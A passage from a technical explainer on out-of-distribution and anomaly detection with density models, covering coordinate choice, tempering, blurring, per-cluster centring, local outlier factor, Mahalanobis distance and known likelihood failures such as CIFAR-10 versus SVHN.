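with the other coordinates held fixed. The map stretches space by p(x)/s(x), so the new density at x is p(x) divided by p(x)/s(x), which is s(x). One could thus make the wide cluster denser than the tight one. In the example on a line, stretching the tight cluster fourfold gives it a standard deviation of 2 and half the peak density of the wide one.

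A change of representation can alter the densities of individual points even if the data must keep a particular distribution, such as a standard normal. Le Lan and Dinh prove that for any two points in two or more dimensions, some continuous invertible map swaps their densities while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. They transform a small region so that its density is uniform, rotate its interior so that the two points change places, and then reverse the transformation. Entropy and variance stay the same, but an outlier can take the density of an ordinary input. Two detectors with equally uniform densities can therefore flag different inputs as unfamiliar.

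### Are some coordinates better justified?

Linear changes of coordinates preserve the density ranking because they stretch space by the same factor everywhere, but common nonlinear changes alter it. In *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations*, Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues (2022) trained one flow on simulated particle collisions described by two masses, and another on the logarithms of the same masses. The 1% of collisions with the lowest density overlapped by only about 20% between the two flows. In *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024) calculated how log-density changes when colours are described by hue, saturation and brightness instead of red, green and blue. Across 20 CIFAR-10 images, the shift ranged from 0.18 to 1.76 bits per value. That range is wider than the 1.07-bit difference between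 the average log-densities of CIFAR-10 and SVHN in an earlier experiment, so the choice of colour system could change which images a threshold flags.

Kasieczka and colleagues conclude that no coordinates are best in advance, but that some are best for a given hypothesis about the anomalies. This follows from the density ratio, because scoring by density in some coordinates is optimal when OOD inputs are uniform in those coordinates. Choosing coordinates therefore amounts to guessing how OOD inputs are distributed. Le Lan and Dinh similarly point out that a density is always relative to some measure of volume, and that a ratio to a background density makes the choice of measure explicit.

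From this point of view, the cumulative distribution function is a poor choice of coordinates for detection. Inputs spread uniformly in those coordinates have the same distribution as the data, so using them amounts to guessing that OOD inputs look like ordinary ones. If a sensor's faults are about equally likely to produce any voltage in its range, volts are a better choice. Such knowledge is harder to find for images. Le Lan and Dinh argue that even meaningful features, such as an object's size or angle, do not determine which coordinates to use, because one can still change the densities by stretching each feature's scale.

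Whether a model is smoother than the data also depends on the coordinates. In coordinates where the data are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, they have the highest possible entropy, so no model on that interval can be smoother. The blurred model is more uniform than the data in the original coordinates but less uniform than the data in the new ones.

A change of coordinates multiplies both densities at an input by the same factor, so the model's error, log q(x) − log p(x), stays the same. The overconfidence gap is therefore the same in all coordinates, although measuring it requires the true density. The true difference in log-density between clusters depends on the coordinates. It is zero in coordinates that make the data uniform, so any difference between clusters in the model's log-density in those coordinates is the overconfidence gap.

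## Does a flatter density detect unfamiliar inputs better?

Whether a flatter density improves detection depends on how one flattens it. Flattening reduces the log-density difference between clusters, which might help a single threshold treat them more equally. But raising the density to a power changes no decisions, and blurring it usually makes the detector worse near tight clusters. Subtracting each cluster's own average can make the detector much better.

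### Raising the density to a power

Tempering raises a density p to a power β between 0 and 1 and rescales the result so that it adds up to 1 again:

log p_β(x) = β log p(x) − log Z

Z is the total of p^β over all inputs. In the example with two clusters in 100 dimensions, β = 0.5 reduces the difference between the average log-densities from 69.3 to 34.7 nats. The variance of log-density falls to a quarter of its original value, and the slope against the true log-density is 0.5. By both measures, the tempered density is flatter than the data density.

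Tempering preserves the ranking of inputs by density, so it cannot change the AUROC, and a threshold that rejects 5% of the data rejects the same inputs as before.

The power does matter if a detector combines the log-density with another term. For example, β log p(x) − log r(x) ranks inputs differently for different values of β, so tempering p alone would worsen an otherwise optimal density ratio.

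### Blurring the density

Blurring a density is equivalent to adding normal noise with standard deviation h to the data, so a normal cluster's variance in each direction grows from σ² to σ² + h². With h = 1, the model's standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.41 for the wide cluster and from 0.5 to 1.12 for the tight one.

This does change the ranking. Suppose a threshold rejects 5% of the data, all from the wide cluster, and write s and t for the blurred standard deviations of the wide and tight clusters. The detector then accepts everything around the tight cluster up to a radius R, where

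R² = t² × [100 ln(s²/t²) + 118.5/s²]

The number 118.5 is the squared distance from the wide centre beyond which 10% of the wide cluster's members lie.

| Standard deviation of the blur | Difference in average log-density (nats) | Accepted radius around the tight cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3 | 8.0 |
| 0.5 | 60.8 | 9.7 |
| 1 | 38.5 | 11.5 |
| 2 | 15.2 | 13.0 |

The accepted region was already too large for members that usually lie about 5.0 from the centre, and blurring enlarges it further. Without a blur, the threshold is 129 nats below the log-density at the tight centre. With h = 1 it is only 53 nats below, which on its own would shrink the region. But the blurred log-density also falls five times more slowly with squared distance, which outweighs the smaller drop.

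Blurring doesn't help with uniformly spread OOD inputs either. The accepted radius around the wide cluster stays at 10.9, so with h = 1 the accepted region around the tight cluster becomes larger than the one around the wide cluster. Together, the two regions have about 300 times the volume that the correct density would accept.

Tempering with a power of 0.555 also reduces the difference to 38.5 nats, but it leaves the accepted radius at 8.0. The log-density difference therefore doesn't determine how well a detector works.

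Blurring a density can change how it ranks inputs. A kernel density estimator with very narrow bumps ranks inputs by their distance to the nearest training example, because that example's bump dominates the sum. With very wide bumps, it ranks them by their average squared distance to all the training examples, which equals the squared distance to the overall mean plus a constant. For two equal clusters, the overall mean lies in the empty gap between them, so the estimator assigns its highest density there.

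In *Locally Varying Distance Transform for Unsupervised Visual Anomaly Detection*, Lin, Liu and Liu tried narrow and wide bumps on real images. They reduced the images to 100 dimensions and used density as the score, with the anomalies mixed into the data. With a bump width of 0.2, the AUROC on STL-10 photographs fell rapidly as the share of anomalies rose. With a width of 1, the bumps covered almost all the points, and the detector was stable but somewhat inaccurate. Lin and colleagues suspect that the averaging had become too coarse.

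### When blurring can help

Blurring is more useful when the model's peaks are errors. For example, the normal distribution fitted to 200 training examples in 100 dimensions gives new members log-densities 37 nats too low on average. If the true variance is 1 in every direction, the fitted variances range from about 0.09 to 2.9.

A blur with h = 1 adds 1 to every fitted variance. This reduces the shortfall on new members to about 10 nats, even though the blurred model is now too wide. The difference between training examples and new members drops from 53 nats to about 6. Applying the same blur to a tight, well-fitted cluster would enlarge the accepted region as before, so it is better to blur only the clusters that the model overfits.

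A related effect may occur in normalizing flows. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (Cook, Lavoie and Waslander, 2024) reports on flows trained on features, which are the numbers an image classifier computes just before its class scores. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and SVHN as the OOD data, the AUROC was 0.961 after one pass through the training data and 0.844 after a thousand. During training, log-densities rose for the training, held-out and OOD images, and those of the held-out images gradually separated from those of the training images.

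Overfitting in the usual sense explains only part of this. The AUROC peaked long before the held-out log-density began to fall, so detection got worse while the flow's fit to new in-distribution data was still improving. The flow may be smoother at that early stage than when fully trained, but Cook and colleagues did not measure its flatness or try blurring the fully trained flow. They also compared three types of flow and found that better density models were not consistently better at detection. On CIFAR-100, for example, the simple RealNVP reached an AUROC of 0.863, while the more accurate residual flow reached 0.803.

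### Centring each cluster

Instead of changing the density, one can subtract each cluster's mean log-density from the scores of the inputs assigned to it:

centred score(x) = log q(x) − mₖ

where k is the cluster of x and mₖ is the mean of log q over that cluster's members. For a correctly modelled normal cluster in d dimensions, this equals (d − D²)/2, where D is the distance to the centre in the cluster's own standard deviations. The width and the share of the cluster have both cancelled out.

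The table compares the methods at a threshold that rejects 5% of the data. The faults are again OOD inputs centred on the tight cluster with a standard deviation of 0.75.

| | Correct density | Tempered, β = 0.5 | Blurred, h = 1 | Centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between cluster averages (nats) | 69.3 | 34.7 | 38.5 | 0 |
| Accepted radius, wide cluster | 10.9 | 10.9 | 10.9 | 11.2 |
| Accepted radius, tight cluster | 8.0 | 8.0 | 11.5 | 5.6 |
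| Faults missed | 84% | 84% | practically all | 0.01% |
| AUROC for faults | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Accepted volume, relative to the correct density | 1 | 1 | 300 | 11 |

Centring accepts the same regions as a separate 95% cut-off for each cluster, so it has the same weakness against uniformly spread OOD inputs.

The centred score is equivalent to a density with different cluster weights. Subtracting 69.3 nats more from the tight cluster's scores changes the ranking in the same way as giving the wide cluster about 10³⁰ times the probability of the tight one. The two clusters' peaks then have equal height, but the density within each cluster is as steep as before, so the benefit comes from removing the difference between clusters.

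Centring also requires a rule for assigning inputs to clusters. If each input goes to the cluster that contributes most to its density, the score jumps by 69.3 nats at the boundary between the two clusters. The jump is harmless in the example because the boundary lies far outside both accepted regions, but it could cause errors if the clusters were closer together.

Clusters with the same average log-density can still have different false-alarm rates, because the spread of log-density may differ. In the blurred model, log-density has a standard deviation of 3.5 nats within the wide cluster and 1.4 within the tight one. After centring, a threshold that rejects 5% of the data would reject 9.8% of the wide cluster and 0.2% of the tight one. Setting a separate percentile threshold for each cluster would avoid this.

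### The local outlier factor

When there are no cluster labels, a detector can compare an input with its nearest neighbours instead. The local outlier factor (LOF), which Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues introduced in *LOF* in 2000, does this with distances. They argued that for many purposes a degree of being an outlier is more meaningful than a yes-or-no label. For a chosen number of neighbours k, the calculation is

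reach(x, o) = the larger of: distance from x to o; distance from o to its k-th nearest neighbour

local density of x = 1 / (average of reach(x, o) over the k nearest neighbours o of x)

LOF(x) = average local density of those neighbours / local density of x

A value near 1 means x is about as densely surrounded as its neighbours, and a higher value means it is more isolated. Taking the larger of the two distances keeps the result stable when points lie very close together.

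For example, suppose a dense cluster on a line has points every 0.1 from 0 to 1, and a sparse cluster far away has points 1 apart. With k = 2, a new input at 1.5 has neighbours at 1 and 0.9, so its average reach is 0.55. An interior point of the sparse cluster has an average reach of 1, so by local density alone, the new input looks more familiar. But the new input's neighbours have an average reach of only 0.15, so its LOF is 0.55/0.15, or about 3.7. The interior point has a LOF of 1.

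The same correction works in the 100-dimensional example. Members of the tight cluster are typically 7.1 apart, members of the wide cluster are typically 14.1 apart, and a fault is about 9.0 from the tight cluster's members, so distance alone ranks the fault as more familiar than members of the wide cluster. The fault's LOF is roughly 9.0/7.1, or 1.3, while members of both clusters have values close to 1.

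*CDF Transform-and-Shift* (2018) gives the general reason detectors based on the distance to the k-th neighbour miss such inputs: an anomaly beside a dense cluster can have a higher density than normal points elsewhere. It proposes rescaling the space, in effect choosing new coordinates, so that dense and sparse regions become more alike and a global density threshold can work. In one of its examples, no single threshold can separate three normal clusters until the space is rescaled.

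Another correction adjusts the distance to each reference example for the density around that example, then takes the smallest adjusted distance. *Local Density-Based Anomaly Score Normalization for Domain Generalization* (2025) does this to reduce the effect of density differences between reference clusters.

All these corrections depend on the neighbours belonging to the right cluster. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes how, in a detector for unusual machine sounds, the sorted distances to the neighbours jump when a neighbourhood of fixed size reaches outside its cluster. If a cluster has ten members and k is 20, at least half the neighbours of any input near it come from elsewhere. A genuine member and a nearby fault then have almost the same LOF, and both values can be well above 1.

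Anomalies can also be one another's neighbours. Lin and colleagues mixed unlabelled anomalies into the data and varied their share. On features of STL-10 photographs, LOF had an AUROC of 0.996 when anomalies made up 0.1% of the data, but only 0.388 when they made up 10%. At 10%, there were probably enough similar anomalies to form dense neighbourhoods of their own.

Their own method divides the data into 300 clusters and compares an input's distance to each centre with the distances of that cluster's members to the same centre. Its AUROC on the same data was 0.998 with 0.1% anomalies and 0.977 with 30%. These results don't show much about differences between clusters, because each test had only one normal class. A one-class support vector machine, which draws a single boundary around the data, reached 0.996 with 0.1% anomalies.

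Further tests with two or three normal classes are more relevant. Averaged over the shares of anomalies, the AUROC on STL-10 fell from 0.986 to 0.909 for the cluster-based method and from 0.922 to 0.778 for the single boundary. The AUROC of the cluster-based method fell less on five of six image collections, although the drops on CIFAR-10 were almost equal. Lin and colleagues didn't report LOF for these tests.

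### Mahalanobis distance within each cluster

The distance D in the centred score is called the Mahalanobis distance. For cluster k, it is

Dₖ(x) = √[(x − μₖ)ᵀ Σₖ⁻¹ (x − μₖ)]

Here μₖ is the centre and Σₖ the covariance matrix of cluster k. The usual score is the smallest of these distances across clusters. For well-separated normal clusters, this score gives the same ranking near the data as the centred log-density, and it has no jump at the boundary between clusters.

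The correction works only if each cluster has its own covariance. If the two clusters in the example share one average covariance, the score reduces to ordinary distance from the nearest centre. A threshold that rejects 5% of the data then accepts every point within 10.9 of either centre, which is worse for the tight cluster than using the correct density. However, separate covariances are harder to estimate because a small cluster may have too few examples.

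Giving each cluster its own covariance still models it as an ellipsoid. Nguyen, Gamboa and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Statistical Depth and Fermat Distance for Uncertainty Quantification*, trained a small network on two crescent-shaped classes and found that Mahalanobis distance in its feature space captured their shape very poorly. Plain distance to the nearest class centre looked better.

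Nguyen and colleagues propose a score called lens depth, which makes no assumption about a cluster's shape. Two randomly drawn data points are each the center of a ball whose radius is the distance between the points. The lens depth of x is the probability that x lies in both balls. To follow curved clusters, they measure distance along paths through the data points and raise the length of each step to a power, usually 7. One step of length 10 then adds 10 million to the path's length, while ten steps of length 1 add only 10, so the shortest path avoids empty space.

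Lens depth also shows why it matters to score clusters separately. On a line with ordinary distance, x lies in both balls exactly when it is between the two random points, so its depth is 2F(1 − F), where F is the share of the data below x. For two equal clusters, the depth is 0.5 anywhere in the gap but only 0.375 at the centre of either cluster. If we compute the depth within each cluster and keep the larger value, the centres score 0.5 and the gap scores nearly 0. Nguyen and colleagues found the same problem with three clusters in the plane, and scoring the clusters separately fixed it.

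They then tested lens depth on classifier features. With Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, as the in-distribution data and handwritten digits as the OOD data, lens depth had an AUROC of 0.971, compared with 0.943 for distance to the nearest class centre. They quote 0.942 for Mahalanobis distance from an earlier paper, so part of the difference between it and lens depth may come from the network. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, lens depth had an AUROC of 0.936, compared with 0.926 for nearest-neighbour distance in the same features, although the original nearest-neighbour paper reported 0.959. These results suggest that a cluster's shape matters, but they don't separate the effect of shape from the effect of correcting for the cluster's density.

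### Feature uniformity in 80 classifiers

Cook and colleagues also asked which classifiers provide good features for density-based detection. They scaled each feature vector z to length 1, so that all the features lie on a sphere, and computed two quantities:

uniformity = −log of the average of exp(−2‖z(x) − z(y)‖²)

tolerance = average of z(x)·z(y), counting pairs with different labels as 0

Both averages run over pairs of in-distribution images. Uniformity is 0 if all the features are identical and close to 4 if they cover a high-dimensional sphere evenly. Tolerance is higher when images of the same class have similar features.

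This uniformity describes how widely a classifier spreads its features, and it can be high even if their density is far from flat. For example, 1,000 extremely tight, equal clusters in perpendicular directions have a uniformity of 3.95, almost the maximum, even though nearly all of the sphere is empty and the density has 1,000 very high peaks.

Cook and colleagues took 80 existing classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained a flow on each classifier's features and measured how well it detected images from a collection of textures. The AUROC correlated at −0.68 with uniformity and 0.72 with tolerance, so detection tended to work better when the features were compact and each class formed a tight cluster. Cook and colleagues suggest that such features are easier for the flow to model and leave more low-density space for OOD inputs.

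If anything, this is evidence against the idea that a flatter density helps, but it is indirect, because the study did not vary the flatness of the flow on fixed features. The classifiers also differed in accuracy, which had a correlation of 0.50 with uniformity, and in the number of features, which varied between architectures (2,048 for one common network and 768 for another).

Another problem is that the correlations were measured with only textures as OOD data. In separate tests of these two networks, the flow detected textures better with ResNet50 (AUROC 0.982) than with Swin-T (0.929). It detected three other OOD collections better with Swin-T, including photographs of plants and animals (0.922, compared with 0.818 for ResNet50). A correlation over 80 classifiers could therefore be quite different with other OOD images.

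### Evening out energy scores on graphs

Some training methods reduce the variation in a detector's scores directly. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs*, studied networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as scientific papers linked by citations. Their familiarity score is the negative energy:

−E = log(e^z₁ + e^z₂ + … + e^z_C)

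Here z₁ to z_C are the classifier's raw scores for its C classes. Adding 5 to all of them leaves the class probabilities unchanged but raises the negative energy by 5. Ordinary classifier training therefore doesn't determine the level of the negative energy, which can vary between nodes for reasons unrelated to familiarity.

An earlier method, GNNSafe, averages each node's score with those of its neighbours, so one extreme score can affect many nodes. For example, if a node's own score counts for half, a node with a score of 5 and four neighbours with scores of 5, 5, 5 and 45 gets a new score of 10. Yang and colleagues add two penalties during training to prevent this. The bound penalty is the variance of the length of the vector (z₁, …, z_C) across nodes, divided by the average length. The uniform penalty is the variance of the sum of its entries, divided by the average sum.

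They claim that vectors of length M have negative energies between log C − M/√C and log C + M/√C. The upper limit is wrong. With seven classes, a vector with one entry of 10 and six zeros has length 10 and negative energy 10.0, but the formula allows at most 5.7. The negative energy can never exceed log C + M, though, so controlling the length still keeps it bounded.

The table gives the AUROC on three graphs when training included no OOD examples. In the Cora citation graph, the OOD nodes had altered links, blended features or classes left out of training. In Twitch, they came from other social networks, and in Arxiv, they were papers published after 2017.

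| | Cora (average) | Twitch | Arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNSafe | 0.913 | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Uniform penalty only | 0.693 | 0.654 | 0.615 |
| Bound penalty only | 0.926 | 0.862 | 0.719 |
| Both penalties | 0.944 | 0.900 | 0.724 |

The bound penalty accounts for most of the gain. The uniform penalty alone made detection worse on all three graphs, although it helped when combined with the bound. Yang and colleagues suggest that the uniform penalty cannot reliably control the shifts while the energies are unbounded. Some improvements were large. For example, with altered links in Cora, the share of OOD nodes that a 95% threshold let through fell from 73% to 26%. On Arxiv, the gain was small, and classification accuracy fell from 53.4% to 51.2%.

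Making scores more even can help when some of their variation is arbitrary. The variation in a correct log-density isn't arbitrary, because it reflects real differences in the data. The experiments didn't compare false-alarm rates between classes, so we can't tell from them whether the penalties made the detector fairer to different clusters.

### Label smoothing and nearest-neighbour density

Label smoothing trains a classifier on target probabilities less extreme than 1 and 0. With ten classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the target is 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. This flattens the class probabilities, but it tends to pull the features of each class into a tighter cluster.

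Bahri, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Label Smoothed Embedding Hypothesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested whether the tighter clusters help a detector based on nearest neighbours. For each of several layers of the network, they computed

distance from x to its nearest training example / average of that distance over the training examples

and averaged the result over the layers. The divisor is the same for every input, so it puts the layers on a common scale without correcting for differences between clusters.

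The theory assumes that smoothing shrinks the in-distribution data by a larger factor than the distances to outliers. For example, if the data shrink to a fifth of their size and the distances to outliers halve, the ratio of an outlier's distance to an in-distribution point's distance grows by a factor of 2.5. The proof requires the data to fill a single convex region, so it doesn't cover separate clusters.

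The experiments used small networks, with five runs for each result. Smoothing improved the AUROC on 26 of 31 pairs of datasets, including these:

| Training data | OOD data | Without smoothing | With smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | MNIST (digits) | 0.969 | 0.997 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | 0.722 | 0.855 |
| CelebA (faces) | SVHN | 0.441 | 0.520 |

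The exceptions include MNIST against other handwritten digits, where the AUROC fell from 0.966 to 0.950, and CIFAR-10 against Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, where it fell from 0.980 to 0.960. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the AUROC stayed below chance at 0.38, while using the classifier's highest class probability as the score gave 0.725. Bahri and colleagues also found that more smoothing helped only up to a point, which depended on the data and the network.

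*Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports the opposite result. Label smoothing always made detection worse, and more smoothing made it worse still. The paper's explanation is that smoothing trains the network to make less certain predictions on ordinary inputs, so they look more like OOD inputs. Smoothing makes the class probabilities flatter and the feature clusters tighter, so it can hurt a detector that uses those probabilities while helping one that uses distances between features.

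## On which inputs has likelihood scoring failed?

In the best-known failure of likelihood scoring, models trained on photographs of objects and animals give higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to photographs like those they were trained on. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues found this in three families of model and several pairs of image collections (*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, 2018). Later studies found similar results for sketches, cartoons and blurred photographs. Likelihood scoring rarely fails this way on tables of measurements.

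### House numbers and handwritten digits

Nalisnick and colleagues trained one copy of Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10 and another on Fashion-MNIST. They used each model to score new images from the collection it was trained on and images from a different collection, which was SVHN house numbers for the CIFAR-10 model and MNIST handwritten digits for the Fashion-MNIST model. The scores are in bits per value, which is the negative base-2 log-density divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower score means a higher density.

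| Images scored | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 3.386 | 2.902 |
| New images from the same collection | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| OOD images (SVHN or MNIST) | 2.389 | 1.833 |
| An image of one flat shade | 0.589 | 0.339 |
| Random images | 15.773 | 8.686 |

Under the model trained on CIFAR-10, SVHN images average 1.075 bits per value less than new CIFAR-10 images. Over 3,072 values, that makes their log-density about 2,290 nats higher. The whole distribution of SVHN scores is shifted towards high density, so the gap isn't due to a few extreme images. A Glow trained on SVHN reached 2.057 bits per value on new SVHN images, only 0.33 better than the model trained on CIFAR-10.

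PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder ranked both pairs in the same order. Glow also assigned higher densities to SVHN than to data from its training distribution when it was trained on CelebA or ImageNet. The ImageNet model did the same for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but by a smaller margin.

SVHN still received higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 in three further experiments. Averaging the densities of five separately trained Glows made almost no difference. SVHN's likelihoods were higher throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped. In the ordinary Glow, the difference came from the volume term, log |det J|, but SVHN's likelihoods were still higher when Nalisnick and colleagues restricted Glow to maps that change volume by the same factor everywhere.

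The last two rows of the table show the extremes. An image of a single shade has a far higher density than real photographs. Random images have a lower density than they would under a uniform model, which gives every image 8 bits per value. Likelihood scoring therefore detects random images easily. If they are uniform noise, as seems likely, they are also the OOD inputs for which likelihood scoring is optimal in theory.

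### The failure runs one way

The failure disappeared when Nalisnick and colleagues swapped the training and test datasets. Glow trained on SVHN gave CIFAR-10 images lower densities than SVHN images, and Glow trained on MNIST gave images of clothing lower densities than handwritten digits. Kim and colleagues trained Glow on each dataset in five pairs, tested it against the other dataset in the pair, and reported the AUROC.

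| Collections A and B | Trained on A, with B as OOD data | Trained on B, with A as OOD data |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | 0.072 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-100 and SVHN | 0.085 | 0.990 |
| CelebA and SVHN | 0.154 | 0.985 |
| CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 | 0.486 | 0.526 |
| CelebA and CIFAR-10 | 0.748 | 0.509 |

The high values in the right-hand column are weak evidence of good detection. Glow trained on CIFAR-10 gives the SVHN image the higher density in 92.8% of pairs, and training on SVHN instead raises this only to 99.0%. A fixed score that ignored the training data and ranked plain images above busy ones could do nearly as well. The choice of training set matters more for faces and CIFAR-10. Glow gives the face the higher density in 49% of pairs after training on CIFAR-10 and in 75% after training on faces.

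A detector tested in only one direction can therefore look excellent or useless depending on which collection the experimenter chose for training.

### Sketches, cartoons and blurred photographs

In *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models*, Sehwag, Hazirbas and colleagues (2022) checked whether a model's log-density could identify the rare kinds of images they wanted to generate. They scored several collections with DenseFlow, a normalizing flow for ImageNet photographs. The average negative log-density was 3.4 for real ImageNet images, 2.9 for photographs chosen to be close to ImageNet but outside it, 2.5 for artistic renditions and 1.2 for sketches. The model gave sketches by far the highest density, even though the training data contain few of them.

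But rarity alone wouldn't give sketches a low density. If sketches form a separate cluster with a millionth of the data, their small share lowers their log-density by only 13.8 nats. If the figures are in bits per value, as is usual for image models, sketches score 2.2 bits per value higher than photographs, or about 4,700 nats for a 32-by-32-pixel colour image. A sketch is mostly blank paper, so even an accurate density could be higher for sketches than for photographs.

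Sehwag and colleagues found that a diffusion model's log-density estimates for 2,000 ImageNet photographs correlated poorly with two measures of how close each photograph's neighbours are in a classifier's feature space. They did not score sketches with a diffusion model.

Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, searched for the images to which diffusion models assign the highest densities. Their method generates an image in the usual way until a chosen amount of noise remains, then follows a deterministic path towards the highest-density image that could have produced the noisy one. The path reaches that image almost exactly if the data are normally distributed and only approximately otherwise, but the resulting images had higher densities than ordinary samples in every comparison.

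What these images looked like depended on when the method switched to the deterministic path. With a lot of noise left they were nearly blank, with a moderate amount they looked like cartoons, and with little they were blurry photographs. None of the training collections contained cartoons. Ordinary sampling practically never produces such images, despite their high density. (The same is true of the centre of a normal cluster in 100 dimensions.)

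Karczewski and colleagues also blurred real photographs of faces and scored them with a diffusion model trained on faces. Blurring always raised the density the model assigned, and more blur raised it further. A camera monitor that relied on this density would rate the pictures as more familiar as the lens went out of focus.

Across the blurred and unblurred photographs, log-density had a 97% correlation with how little information the image contained, measured by the size of its compressed PNG file. The correlation is probably weaker for ordinary photographs, because six of every seven images in the comparison were deliberately blurred, some very heavily, which greatly widened the range of file sizes.

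### How models rank the images of one collection

If density models assign higher density to simple images, they would do so for in-distribution images too. Lu and colleagues tested this by ranking the CIFAR-10 test images by density under several networks. Images with smooth backgrounds and large even areas had the highest densities, and cluttered, highly textured images had the lowest.

Some of these networks provide a density directly, including Glow and the autoregressive models PixelCNN++ and iGPT. Others, such as I-JEPA and DINOv2, only turn an image into a list of features. For these, Lu and colleagues extend the formula for flows:

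score(x) = log b(f(x)) + log σ₁ + log σ₂ + … + log σᵣ

Here f(x) is the list of features, and b is a simple reference density for them, such as a normal distribution. The σ's are the nonzero singular values of the Jacobian, which measure how strongly the features respond to small changes to the image in r different directions. In a flow, r equals the number of pixel values, and the sum of the logs of the σ's is log |det J|.

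The table compares the rankings with two measures of simplicity that involve no density model: the image's size as a JPEG file and the sum of the brightness differences between neighbouring pixels. Smaller values count as simpler on both measures. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Ranking by | Correlation with JPEG simplicity | With small brightness differences | With the diffusion model's ranking |
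|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| Diffusion model | 0.76 | 0.49 | 1 |
| iGPT | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| I-JEPA | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.46 |

PixelCNN++ scores correlate more strongly with JPEG file size than with iGPT scores (0.75), although both models were trained on the same images. Their correlation with the diffusion model's scores is more surprising than the number alone suggests, because the diffusion model was trained on ImageNet photographs rather than CIFAR-10. Lu and colleagues had to enlarge the CIFAR-10 images before scoring them with the diffusion model.

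In Glow, the volume term, log |det J|, almost completely determines the ranking by log-density. Its rank correlation with the log-density is 0.9975, compared with 0.588 for the density of the noise. This agrees with what Nalisnick and colleagues saw in the ordinary Glow, but their restricted version shows that the volume term isn't necessary for the failure.

Part of the shared ranking may be correct. If plain photographs lie closer together in pixel space than busy ones, as the results of Guth and colleagues suggest, an accurate model should rank the plain ones higher.

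### Training on the most complex images

Lu and colleagues then tested whether changing the training data would change the ranking. They retrained three models on the lowest-density tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images, and again on only the lowest-density image, which was the same for all three original models. The table gives the rank correlation between each retrained model's ranking of the test images and the original model's, at two points during training.

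| Training images | Glow | iGPT | PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Most complex tenth | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.80 and 0.94 | 0.91 and 0.98 |
| One complex image | 0.89 and 0.84 | 0.96 and 0.94 | 0.13 and 0.13 |

After training on one cluttered image, Glow still ranked the test images much as it did after training on all 50,000. An untrained Glow already had a correlation of 0.48, so some of the preference comes from the network's architecture. In iGPT, the preference appears only with training, but one image is enough to produce it.

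When trained on one image, PixelCNN++ instead seems to rank test images by how much their colours and textures resemble that image, which is closer to what a detector needs. The result shows that a network trained on very little data need not rank images by simplicity. Lu and colleagues suspect that PixelCNN++ overfits the local appearance of the training image.

The experiment with the most complex tenth is more relevant to detection, because a real detector would learn from thousands of images. Simple images are unusual in that experiment because the training set contains few or none of them, yet all three models give them the highest densities. A detector trained only on cluttered scenes would probably score a nearly empty scene as very familiar.

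### The DINOv2 exception and scores that are not densities

DINOv2 did not follow the pattern on CIFAR-10. Its ranking was almost uncorrelated with those of the diffusion model (−0.05), PixelCNN++ (−0.07) and iGPT (−0.02), and was clearly positively correlated only with I-JEPA's (0.42). Lu and colleagues suggest that enlarging the CIFAR-10 images disrupted DINOv2's ranking because it was trained on much larger images. But they also enlarged the images for I-JEPA and the diffusion model, so their explanation also requires some factor specific to DINOv2.

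The exception disappeared on larger ImageNet photographs, where DINOv2, I-JEPA and the diffusion model had correlations of 0.54 to 0.57 with one another and 0.51 to 0.66 with JPEG simplicity. These figures seem to come only from photographs of eagles, which is a narrow basis for a claim about images in general.

It is also unclear what the scores for DINOv2 and I-JEPA measure. A density must add up to 1 over all possible inputs, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their score for such networks need not. For example, if each input consists of two numbers and the network's only feature is the first, the score stays the same however much the second changes, so its total over all inputs is infinite.

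This limits what we can conclude from the results for these two networks. A normalised model can raise the density of simple images only by lowering it elsewhere, but an unnormalised score has no such constraint. A high score for a plain image may just mean that the network's features respond strongly to small changes in it. The entropy identity doesn't apply to unnormalised scores either. The evidence that density models favour simple images therefore comes mainly from the flows, autoregressive models and diffusion models.

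### Tables of measurements

Kim and colleagues tested whether the same failure occurs in tabular data. They used all 47 tabular datasets in ADBench, a standard collection for anomaly detection, so they could not pick favourable cases. For each dataset, they trained NICE, a simple flow whose map stretches space by the same factor everywhere, on half of the normal examples and tested it on the other half and all the anomalies. They compared it with 13 other detectors, including the local outlier factor and a one-class support vector machine.

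They argue that a low AUROC isn't enough to show that a density model has failed, because the anomalies in a dataset may be hard for any method to find. Their criterion therefore has two conditions:

- the share of the other detectors that have a higher AUROC than the density model exceeds β;
- the smallest lead among those better detectors exceeds γ.

No tabular dataset met both conditions at any tested values of β (8/13 to 12/13) and γ (0.3 to 0.6). By comparison, Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN has an AUROC near 0.07, while other methods exceed 0.90.

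The second condition is very strict, because the density model doesn't count as failing if even one detector beats it by only a tiny margin. A γ of 0.3 is also impossible to reach when the flow's AUROC is above 0.7. But the conclusion doesn't depend on this strictness. Kim and colleagues also tried the average and the largest lead in place of the smallest, and the largest lead of any detector on any tabular dataset was only 0.166.

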